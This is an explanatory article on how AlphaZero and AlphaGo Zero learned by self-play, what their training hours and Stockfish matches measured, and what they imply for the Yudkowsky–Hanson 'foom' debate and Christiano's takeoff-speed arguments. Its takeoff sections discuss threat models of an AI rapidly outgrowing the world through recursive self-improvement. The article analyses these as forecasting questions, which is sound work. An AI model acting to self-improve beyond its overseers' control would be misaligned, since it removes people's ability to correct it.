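# AlphaZero and the debate over how fast AI could take off

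## What AlphaZero did, and what its hours of training measure

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go starting from random moves and given only the rules, and within hours it surpassed the strongest chess and shogi programs at the time. People who study the future of AI became interested in it because of a dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or begins to transform the world.

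In a fast takeoff, AI capabilities jump suddenly, and weaker systems have little impact beforehand. The research group AI Impacts cites a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, by which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a fast one and has pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the program just before AlphaZero. A system that goes from random to superhuman play in an afternoon looks like a small-scale fast takeoff, but how closely it resembles one depends first on what happened during those hours of training.

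### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go programs had played at about the level of strong amateurs for years when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind calls these versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. In both, a neural network (a large adjustable function that a computer tunes on examples) first learned from human games to predict expert players' moves, then improved by playing against itself.

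DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It used no human games and trained entirely by self-play, meaning that it learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it passed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, after 36 hours, and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. A second version with a larger network trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program that still started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

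*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, appeared about seven weeks after AlphaGo Zero. It removed what was specific to Go from the earlier method. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero could make eight training examples from each one. AlphaZero does not use symmetry, since chess pawns, for example, move only forward. It also allows for draws, which AlphaGo Zero had assumed could not happen. Finally, AlphaZero updates one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero let a new version generate training games only after it had beaten the previous best by a set margin.

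DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for all three games but trained a separate copy for each, so the copy that plays chess cannot play Go. Writers on takeoff often confuse AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero. The three days and the 100–0 score come from AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, while the famous four hours come from AlphaZero's chess training.

### How the program learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position s and outputs p, a list of probabilities over the possible moves, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. When training starts, the network's parameters θ are random, so p and v are useless.

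The search is a method from 2006, Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which walks down the tree of possible continuations. At every position along the way the simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the values v that earlier simulations collected beyond that move. U is a bonus for moves that have a high probability in p and few visits so far:

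U = k · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and k sets how widely the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the resulting v in the average for every move that led there. After 800 simulations, the share that began with each move available in the actual position gives a second list of probabilities, π.

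Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 10%. The first few simulations that try it reach positions with a high v, so Q for the sacrifice rises and more simulations try it. If 560 of the 800 simulations do, π for the sacrifice is 70%.

The program draws its move from π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the rules end the game with a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every position in the game is now a training example with two targets, π and z. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

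l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term measures how far p is from π. In the queen example, with all other moves lumped together, this term is about 1.64 when the network gives the sacrifice 10%, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.61 when the network gives it 70%. The last term, with a small constant c, keeps the parameters from growing large, which guards against fitting the examples too closely.

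This loop needs no outside teacher because both targets are, on the whole, better than the outputs they correct. The result z is always correct because the rules determine who won. The probabilities π start from p and add a search of 800 simulations, so they usually favor stronger moves than p does. Training then pulls p towards π, the next search starts from a better p, and its π improves in turn. Silver and colleagues measured how much search added to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 on the same scale.

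A program that learns by self-play can go round in circles, forgetting how to beat old strategies as it learns to beat new ones. Earlier research had led people to expect this, but AlphaGo Zero's training showed no sign of it. Self-play can also get stuck if the program never tries moves that its network rates low. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search, and the search can still reject a bad move that the noise brings up.

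DeepMind did supply some things by hand, though none of them is advice about good play. It matched the network's inputs to the shape of the board and set the size of the exploration noise according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Most importantly, it gave the program the exact rules. The program needs them to search, because they determine what position follows each move, and to score finished games, which gives z.

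### Elo ratings and the match against Stockfish

The papers express strength in Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score between them. If the ratings are R(a) and R(b), the expected score of a against b, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(b) − R(a))/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. (DeepMind's papers print the formula with the exponential function in place of powers of 10. On that version 200 points would give only 62%, and the AlphaGo Zero paper itself equates 200 points with 75%, so the printed form looks like a slip.)

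In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish 8, a free program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish evaluated positions using features that people had designed and tuned, and it searched about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. In shogi, it beat Elmo, the reigning computer champion, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

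In Go, AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It did not play the version trained for 40 days, which was the strongest Go program DeepMind had described.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions under which Stockfish played. A chess program stores positions it has already analysed in memory, in a hash table, and Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte for 64 parallel threads. A contributor to *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, calculated that at 70 million positions a second and ten bytes each, the program would overwrite the whole table about once a second, making it nearly useless in a one-minute search. Programmers also objected to the fixed limit of one minute per move. Competitions normally give each side a stock of time for the whole game, and as The Register's *Checkmate* (2017)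 explained, Stockfish is designed to save time on easy moves and use it on critical ones, which a fixed limit prevents. Others pointed out that Stockfish had no library of openings.

These complaints were fair, and DeepMind addressed most of them. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reported a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, and according to ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* it had 32 gigabytes of hash memory and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, and it won matches that started from the opening positions of the 2016 championship. AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish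 when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The new score, 57.45%, is a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the earlier one. (ChessBase gave 104, which does not fit the results.) So the critics were probably right that the first match had overstated AlphaZero's advantage, but wrong if they expected fair conditions to reverse the result. Still, AlphaZero ran on four of Google's neural-network chips, which Stockfish could not have used, and there is no agreed standard for equal hardware. Outsiders also could not check the matches. Matthew Lai, a member of the team, wrote in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018) that releasing the program would take a lot of work for little scientific value, and that DeepMind had instead published near-runnable pseudocode. Other programmers did rebuild the method from the published description.

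### The hours

The version of AlphaZero that played the 100-game match against Stockfish had trained for nine hours. Many readers thought it had trained for four, because Chess.com's news report, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, gave the score and then added that the program had needed only four hours to "learn" chess. The four-hour figure comes from the training curve, which shows the rise in one system's ability during its own training. DeepMind took snapshots of the network during training, had them play at one second a move, and noted when their Elo rating first exceeded Stockfish's.

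The table gives the times for all three games, as the 2017 preprint stated them and as they stood a year later. A step is one adjustment of the network on a batch of 4,096 positions, and every full run had 700,000 steps.

| Game and program passed | Time to pass it, 2017 | Time to pass it, 2018 | Full run, 2017 | Full run, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 4 hours (300,000 steps) | 4 hours (300,000 steps) | 9 hours, 44 million games | 9 hours, 44 million games |
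| Shogi, Elmo | under 2 hours (110,000 steps) | 2 hours (110,000 steps) | 12 hours, 24 million games | 12 hours, 24 million games |
| Go, AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours (165,000 steps) | 30 hours (74,000 steps) | 34 hours, 21 million games | 13 days, 140 million games |

During training, 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs) generated games, and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network on them. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed about 2.3 years to generate the games that took AlphaZero past Stockfish. AlphaZero reached that point after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If it played at a steady rate, it had by then played about 19 million of its 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

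The same holds for AlphaGo Zero. In the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimates that its three days of training contained about eight years of thinking time, compressed about a thousandfold because so many games ran in parallel.

AlphaZero's four hours of training measure how long a very large parallel computation took, not how quickly the program learns from experience. It learns extremely slowly by that second measure, since chess masters reach their level after a tiny fraction of its 19 million games. Calendar time may well still be the right unit for judging how much warning the world would get. But the training took only hours because DeepMind used so many chips. A developer with 50 such chips and the same algorithm would have waited more than two weeks for the same games.

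The Go figures need more care than the others because DeepMind revised them. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, compared the two versions of the paper. The full Go run had grown from 34 hours to 13 days and from 21 million games to 140 million, while the chess and shogi figures had stayed the same. Yamashita asked whether this was a typing error. That is very unlikely, because the time to pass AlphaGo Lee changed as well, and DeepMind's web article on the *Science* paper, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), repeats both new times.

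The main text of the *Science* paper does not explain the change. It lists 16 second-generation chips for training the network, down from 64 in the preprint, but this cannot fully explain the change, because the times for chess and shogi stayed the same. The settings that Lai posted show one other difference. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters. In the preprint it started at the same value for all three games, but in Lai's settings it started ten times lower for Go than for chess and shogi. Most likely DeepMind trained the Go program again in a different way.

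In the new run, AlphaZero needed fewer steps to pass AlphaGo Lee, but each step drew on far more games. Assuming it played at a steady rate, it had played about 15 million games by then, compared with about 5 million in the old run. Thirty hours on 5,000 chips is 150,000 chip-hours, or about 17 years on a single chip. Claims that AlphaZero mastered Go in eight hours, or in a day and a half, use figures that its developers have replaced.

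### The years before the hours

A training curve begins when the program starts to run, after most of the human work is done. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaGo the culmination of decades of research. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made Go programs much stronger, though still weaker than champions. In 2013, when most specialists thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, researchers got one to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks about two years later.

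Learning by self-play was older still, and for a long time the results were modest. The preprint lists several chess programs that taught themselves at least in part. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess. Giraffe, which Lai wrote for a master's thesis in 2015, reached about the level of an international master through self-play. These programs used what they had learned in a conventional chess search and mostly relied on board features that people had chosen. The new step in 2017 was to combine a deep network and a tree search in one loop, with enough chips to run it millions of times.

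Designing the network also took work. To measure the effect of the design separately from that of self-play, Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same set of games. A newer type of network, taken from image recognition research, added more than 600 Elo points over the design in AlphaGo Lee. Merging the separate networks for moves and values into one added about another 600. People made these design choices, and AlphaGo Zero benefited from them from the start of its training.

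Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* that independent training runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength, so its rise was not one lucky run after a string of failures. However, the reported training hours leave out the tuning. Before AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, DeepMind trained a preliminary network and used it to optimise the search settings, which it optimised again before the 40-day run. AlphaZero reused one common group of settings for all three games, with little adjustment for each, so its four hours of chess training include almost none of that earlier work.

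## The argument from a simple method and a fast rise

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became evidence in an argument that was already nine years old. In late 2008, Yudkowsky, who works at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. They argued about whether AI would "go foom", meaning that one AI system would rise very rapidly and locally to overwhelming ability. Both thought machine intelligence would make the world economy grow much faster, but they disagreed about whether one system could leave the rest of the world behind.

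### The foom debate

Yudkowsky thought that only a few insights separated the AI of 2008 from human ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post that checks the debate's predictions against later events, quotes an estimate of "about ten". Yudkowsky expected these insights to be about architecture, the basic design of a mind rather than its knowledge. He thought an AI with the right architecture could improve its own design, then use the better version to improve it again, and so rise in ability within weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution, arguing that a better brain design had put people far ahead of chimpanzees.

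Hanson thought people had pulled ahead because they could accumulate culture, and he expected AI to progress in a similar way. One of his examples in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book that collects the posts, is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. On this view, many firms would develop AI together, trading specialised parts and knowledge, and none would get very far ahead.

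While AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol in March 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that events had followed his side of the debate. Yudkowsky (2017) made a stronger case, based on AlphaGo Zero, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. He wrote it in October 2017, some weeks before AlphaZero appeared, so AlphaZero's chess and shogi results are a partial test of what he inferred from Go.

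### Better play without human knowledge

People had built up Go knowledge over centuries, including standard corner sequences and a tradition of experts teaching children. DeepMind used none of it for AlphaGo Zero, and the program played better than its predecessors. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, the need for this kind of accumulated knowledge was supposed to stop an AI from gaining ability quickly in many fields at once. That barrier looks weak if a program does better without the knowledge.

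For Go the evidence is good, but the 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee overstates it, because AlphaGo Zero's better network also contributed to that result. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it shared most of the new design but started from human games. It still lost heavily to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero. This shows that AlphaGo Zero could do without human games, but it does not prove that they did harm, because the two programs may have differed in how much they trained.

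AlphaZero's chess result bears more directly on Hanson's view. Stockfish is close to what he had in mind, because many volunteers had improved it in small steps, on top of decades of work on chess programming. AlphaZero beat it without any of that chess knowledge. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post had disagreed about whether this would happen. Zvi expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes, but gjm doubted it. Tactics dominate in chess, and counting the pieces already gives a fair idea of who is ahead, so gjm expected a fast search with simple evaluations to beat a slow search with a large network.

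Zvi was right, but gjm then raised a fair point about hardware. By gjm's estimate, AlphaZero's four chips did about 5,000 times as many operations per second as Stockfish's processors, which is a little over 12 doublings. If each doubling is worth 20 Elo points, the same power would have given Stockfish about 240 points, more than the 100 or so by which it lost the first match. The calculation is very rough, since it treats different kinds of operation as equal and Stockfish could not have run on those chips. Still, chess knowledge had kept Stockfish fairly close with far less computation, so Yudkowsky's summary, "our accumulated skills are crap", is too strong for chess.

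It is also too broad, because although DeepMind discarded human advice about how to play, it kept what people had learned about tree search, image-recognition networks and chip design. That knowledge came from a large research community of the kind Hanson described.

### One laboratory ahead with a simpler design

Yudkowsky also argued that if adapting AI to a new field takes many components from many companies, a single laboratory should not be able to get far ahead. As far as Yudkowsky knew in 2016, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had learned dozens of video games without a team of specialists for each. AlphaGo Zero was simpler and stronger than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas, or both.

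This is good evidence that one team with a simple design can overtake a field of specialists at a narrow task. AlphaZero adds to that evidence because the same team surpassed the leading programs in chess and shogi with nearly the same algorithm. If every field needed its own experts and components, DeepMind's lead in Go should not have carried over with so little extra work.

A foom, however, requires a project to extend its lead faster than rivals can copy its work. DeepMind published its method, and other programmers rebuilt it. Being best at Go also gave the company no special advantage in staying ahead at anything else. If DeepMind's lead came partly from the chips, it depended on the resources of one of the world's largest companies as well as on an insight.

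Later experience with language models gives some idea of how long such a lead lasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, saw the same pattern in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which beat many specialised systems with a simple design and a great deal of computing power. With a year's hindsight, he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. A company could profit greatly from a lead like that, but it falls short of what Yudkowsky described in 2008.

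### Two years without self-improvement

Yudkowsky observed that in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far beyond people that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. His 2008 argument had relied mostly on self-improvement, but Go programs advanced very quickly without it.

Self-play improved AlphaGo Zero only by adjusting the numbers inside its network. DeepMind's engineers made every change to the learning algorithm and the network's design. Yudkowsky was therefore right to infer that AI can improve very quickly at a task while people still do all the design work. But the example cannot show what happens once an AI takes over that work, which was the main subject of his original argument.

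The two years also differ from the three days of training in that they measure the progress trend, which is how much the best available system improves from year to year. Christiano, among others, has tried to measure how sharply progress in Go departed from its earlier trend.

AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi give the argument mixed support. Chess programs had been well beyond human players for years, as Yudkowsky himself noted in 2016. AlphaZero trained quickly, but it was only about 50 to 100 Elo points stronger than the best earlier chess program. In shogi, it scored 91% against Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. Training runs that look equally dramatic can therefore advance one field a little and another a lot. Much of the difference probably depends on how close earlier programs already were to perfect play.

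### The bet that Yudkowsky lost

Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He said reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. He had mentioned the bet earlier, in a comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017). He had bet several thousand dollars that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol, siding with the "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

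Other forecasters were less surprised. Just before the match, those on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Yudkowsky later said he had meant the superforecasters in particular, and recalled that their estimate was closer to 20%.

An outcome can support a person's theory even if they bet against it, as long as their theory made it more likely than the rival theory did. If AlphaGo's win had a 20% chance under Yudkowsky's theory and a 10% chance under Hanson's, the win would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's theory, although both had made it unlikely. Neither man gave such numbers in the 2017 exchange, so the size of the effect is unknown.

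The word "extreme" is harder to defend because it treats the debate as a single scale. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about several things, and AlphaGo's successors do not support the same side on all of them. These systems were simpler and arrived faster than Yudkowsky had expected, but their use of computing power is evidence against his view. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his estimate that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, and his expectation that algorithms would matter much more than hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 chips just to generate AlphaZero's training games.

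Yudkowsky has since accepted part of this criticism. In a 2021 conversation, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks) had changed his views a lot. He had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest reply to Hanson, and had missed the duller possibility that developers could make rapid progress by using thousands more chips. Ngo thought that someone who had known in 2008 that such a surprise was coming should also have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had only ever offered self-improvement as the way an already capable AI would become much more capable, and that he still believed this.

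Yudkowsky also drew a conclusion that points towards a less abrupt takeoff. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript from September 2021, he said that AI might reach human level or somewhat beyond through scale alone, before any foom began. This made it more plausible to him that the world could "hang out" for a while with AI short of superintelligence. Gains that come from adding chips can pause when the money or the chips run out, whereas an AI that is already improving itself may not stop. He doubted that the extra time would help, and still expected an AI well past human ability in all respects to foom.

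### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's 2016 post by comparing firms with nations. A small team in one firm can sometimes make a discovery that greatly improves one product, but such discoveries are rare, and most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones. A nation combines the work of many teams, so no single discovery makes much difference to it and its growth is steadier. Hanson compared a Go program to a product, so he saw nothing very unusual in one team making a large advance in Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, would need a range of abilities more like a nation's. A foom would need discoveries far larger and far more general than those in the history of ordinary software. He thought this possible but believed it had received too much attention.

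He began his October 2017 reply by agreeing that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's. In a later summary of his views, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, the world economy eventually doubles every few months, after a transition of roughly a decade. He doubted only that one small system could outgrow everything else.

Hanson then turned to AlphaGo Zero's simplicity. Computer science already has simple, general tools that do better than people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. None brought AGI close, and Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of this kind. He granted that design can matter a lot within a single tool. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, where the main difficulty is managing the complexity. One narrow system built mainly on one tool is therefore weak evidence of how complex a broad system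 must be. Better evidence would come from broad systems themselves, and the one clear example, the human brain, is arguably complex. He also repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. General-purpose language models have since made that estimate very hard to defend.

Some readers objected that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. DeepMind had removed complicated parts from an existing system and made it stronger, which is different from adding another tool. Hanson responded with an analogy to terrorism. A day with a large attack is weak evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each quiet day is weak evidence that they are not, and the whole record may show no change. This is a good answer to someone who relies on AlphaGo Zero alone, but it becomes less convincing as similar cases accumulate. AlphaZero is only partly a new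 case, since it used nearly the same method, but it showed that the method worked beyond Go.

Hanson kept to his view in AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He called AlphaGo a "lump", his word for an unusually large innovation, but thought it was in line with other lumps in 70 years of computing. People would get more warning of AGI if it needed many small steps than if it came in a single lump. A single lump with an average wait of 200 years would have a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year, including the next.

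Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw more examples of large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero seems to be one, so he presumably wants examples from systems that handle a wider range of tasks. He would also give weight to evidence that human brains differ in important ways in architecture from those of other primates. He thinks modest improvements in watching, imitating and communicating were enough to let culture accumulate. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, supported this with evidence from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* that three-year-old children outperform chimpanzees only in social learning. In 2016 Hanson had asked for evidence closer to AI, in the form of a dataset of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI program produce larger and more general gains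 than other software.

### Surprises for both sides

Some people who followed the debate think deep learning contradicted both men's earlier models, in different ways, and much of the record in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* supports them. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand, but learned systems have far surpassed it. Yudkowsky had expected improvements in one AI project to be of little use to others. Most developers instead settled on one network design, the transformer, and improvements to it can help with language, images and speech.

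The same post gives Hanson a slightly better record overall but leaves open how much human knowledge matters. AlphaGo Zero learned without it, but developers train general systems such as GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 generalised more widely, from a simpler design, than even he had argued in the debate. The post's author searched the debate but found no clear prediction that simple designs would do this.

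## Whether AlphaZero broke the trend of earlier progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano accepted that machine-learning systems usually go from very poor to very good within days of training. He thought this was almost irrelevant to how fast AI will take off, and that the relevant measure is how much better the finished system is than the one its developers could have trained six months earlier.

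Suppose a company trains a new system every six months, and each takes three days to go from random play to slightly above the previous system's level. Every training curve would be nearly vertical, but users would see only gradual improvement. AlphaZero's four hours are likewise the training time of a single system. Whether AlphaZero broke the trend of earlier progress depends on how it compared with the best earlier programs.

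### Why weaker systems should come first

Christiano expects the gap between one system and the next to be small for economic reasons. An AI slightly worse than one that could transform the world would still be enormously valuable, so somebody would build it first. If a simple change could make it ten times better, a developer would probably have found that change already. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the best counterexample in the history of technology, but he thought they had special causes, such as the huge difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions.

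Yudkowsky replied to the essay in September 2021, in a commentary that forms the first part of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one need not have 95% of its ability. He said AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go, so a graph of playing strength would show a jump where a graph of the technology would show a series of small steps. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

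Christiano answered that very few people had been trying to build better Go programs, which left large gains for a well-funded team to find. Even the first AlphaGo took much more engineering work than any earlier Go program. He agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way AlphaZero's skill did, it would rise extremely fast, but he thought such jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes more important and more people work on it.

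Progress in Go is limited evidence for either side of the debate. A large jump there would support Yudkowsky's claim that small technical steps can produce large jumps, but it would not show that the same can happen in a field where many rich companies compete.

### How far ahead Go programs were

Christiano tried to measure the jump in another online discussion that month, with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He started with stones, the handicap that a weaker Go player gets at the beginning of a game. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, a rate that also appears in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*. By 2012 the best programs had reached 4 or 5 dan on the scale for strong amateurs. About four years later, AlphaGo Fan was 4 or 5 stones better, close to the trend. DeepMind's best later system gained about eight more stones. Christiano allowed about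 three stones for extra computing power and estimated that the system was five or six years ahead of the trend.

He then redid the calculation in Elo points and got a larger answer. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and he put DeepMind's system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

The 5 is the number of years from 2012 to 2017. Christiano subtracted at least two years because DeepMind's system used more powerful hardware when it played. He also thought that ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. That left seven to nine years. In a later note, he gave ten years as his best guess, "all things considered", and agreed that this was a lot more than five. He did not break down the increase to ten, but he did say that he had understated how much of the gap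 lay below Lee Sedol's level.

The 3,200 points look about right. In DeepMind's own chart, Crazy Stone, one of the stronger programs before AlphaGo, has a rating of about 1,900. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, nearly 3,300 points higher.

Christiano calls the system in this calculation AlphaZero, but it is AlphaGo Zero, the subject of the paper he cites. AlphaZero played only against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and Silver and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they had not repeated the longer training. The ten years therefore belong to the AlphaGo series as a whole, and there is no evidence that AlphaZero added to them.

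The rate of 200 points a year is the least certain number. At 250, the lead before deductions would fall from 11 years to about 8, and at 150 it would rise to about 16. The ratings from before programs began playing on the online server KGS are also poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats this warning from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading Go programs.

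Yudkowsky also worried that somebody had passed over Elo, the obvious measure, and looked back over the history for one that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference, about 230 points on DeepMind's conversion, and that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. This mostly answers the objection. The choice of measure also did little to help Christiano's case, since the lead grew when he switched to Elo.

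Yudkowsky also doubted that programs had been as strong as 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as very fast games. Going from 5 dan to the top professionals in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Some evidence supports Christiano. The program Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011, and by 2014 it was reportedly a useful training partner even for people preparing to qualify as professionals. Accounts that skip from programs losing to children in the 1990s to the defeat of Lee Sedol make the progress look more sudden than it was.

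Christiano also argued that passing the best human was not a large discontinuity. The top professionals were only a few stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, so an ordinary improvement could be enough for a program to surpass them. He was more impressed by how far DeepMind went beyond that point. According to the blog post *Truth from zero* (2017), AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above the best human's, which is over seven years of progress at the old rate.

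### Chess before and after AlphaZero

People who expect gradual progress tend to prefer chess as an example. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons and chess programs among Christiano's. It accepts that progress jumped in Go and was steady in chess.

The best long record of chess programs comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which played programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, with the top rating rising by about 300 points. Part of that rise came from a new program, Deep Rybka 3, but SSDF also moved some programs to faster computers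 at the same time. The average program on the list gained 120 points.

AlphaZero was almost certainly never on the list, because SSDF ran the games itself and DeepMind did not release the program, so this is not evidence about AlphaZero. The leaders at the end of 2017 and 2018 were Komodo and Stockfish.

AlphaZero's matches suggest a lead of 50 to 100 Elo points over Stockfish 8, or roughly one to two years of progress at the long-run rate of about 50 points a year. Stockfish 8 was already about a year old at the time of the first match, so AlphaZero was perhaps a year ahead of the trend, or not ahead at all. This estimate is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than it looks, for two reasons. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which compresses their ratings, as Silver and colleagues pointed out. Also, as Yudkowsky said in 2021, DeepMind wanted a simpler and more general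 program, not the strongest possible chess program. He tentatively expected the chess record to show a jump for AlphaZero and its relatives, but said he had no strong opinion.

The older kind of program soon caught up. Stockfish 11, released about two years after the first match, still used a hand-written evaluation of positions, but its developers estimated that it was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. Before that release, Leela, an open-source program with a neural network, had won the Top Chess Engine Championship, but Stockfish regained the title in October 2019.

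Stockfish began using neural networks with version 12, in 2020. Its developers adopted a design from shogi that was small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and they kept the program's fast conventional search. Doggers reported a gain of 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, but the top SSDF rating rose by only 44 points that year. Christiano wanted to see another data point, once developers had refined the networks, before judging their effect. The top rating rose by just 13 points in the next three years, before the list ended at the end of 2023, although Leela took first place from Stockfish.

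The Stockfish developers trained version 14 on billions of positions evaluated by Leela, a rival engine that follows AlphaZero's method. They calculated that Stockfish had gained about 80 points a year since 2016. That is faster than the long-run rate, though the two rates were measured under different conditions. In version 16.1, released in 2024, they removed the last of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation.

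Gains since then have been small and regular. On the test list that Pohl (2026) maintains, Stockfish 16, from June 2023, is rated 3,811, version 17 is rated 3,846, version 18 is rated 3,875 and version 19, from September 2026, is rated 3,905, a gain of about 30 points a year. Stockfish 19's developers still used a Leela network to re-score their training positions.

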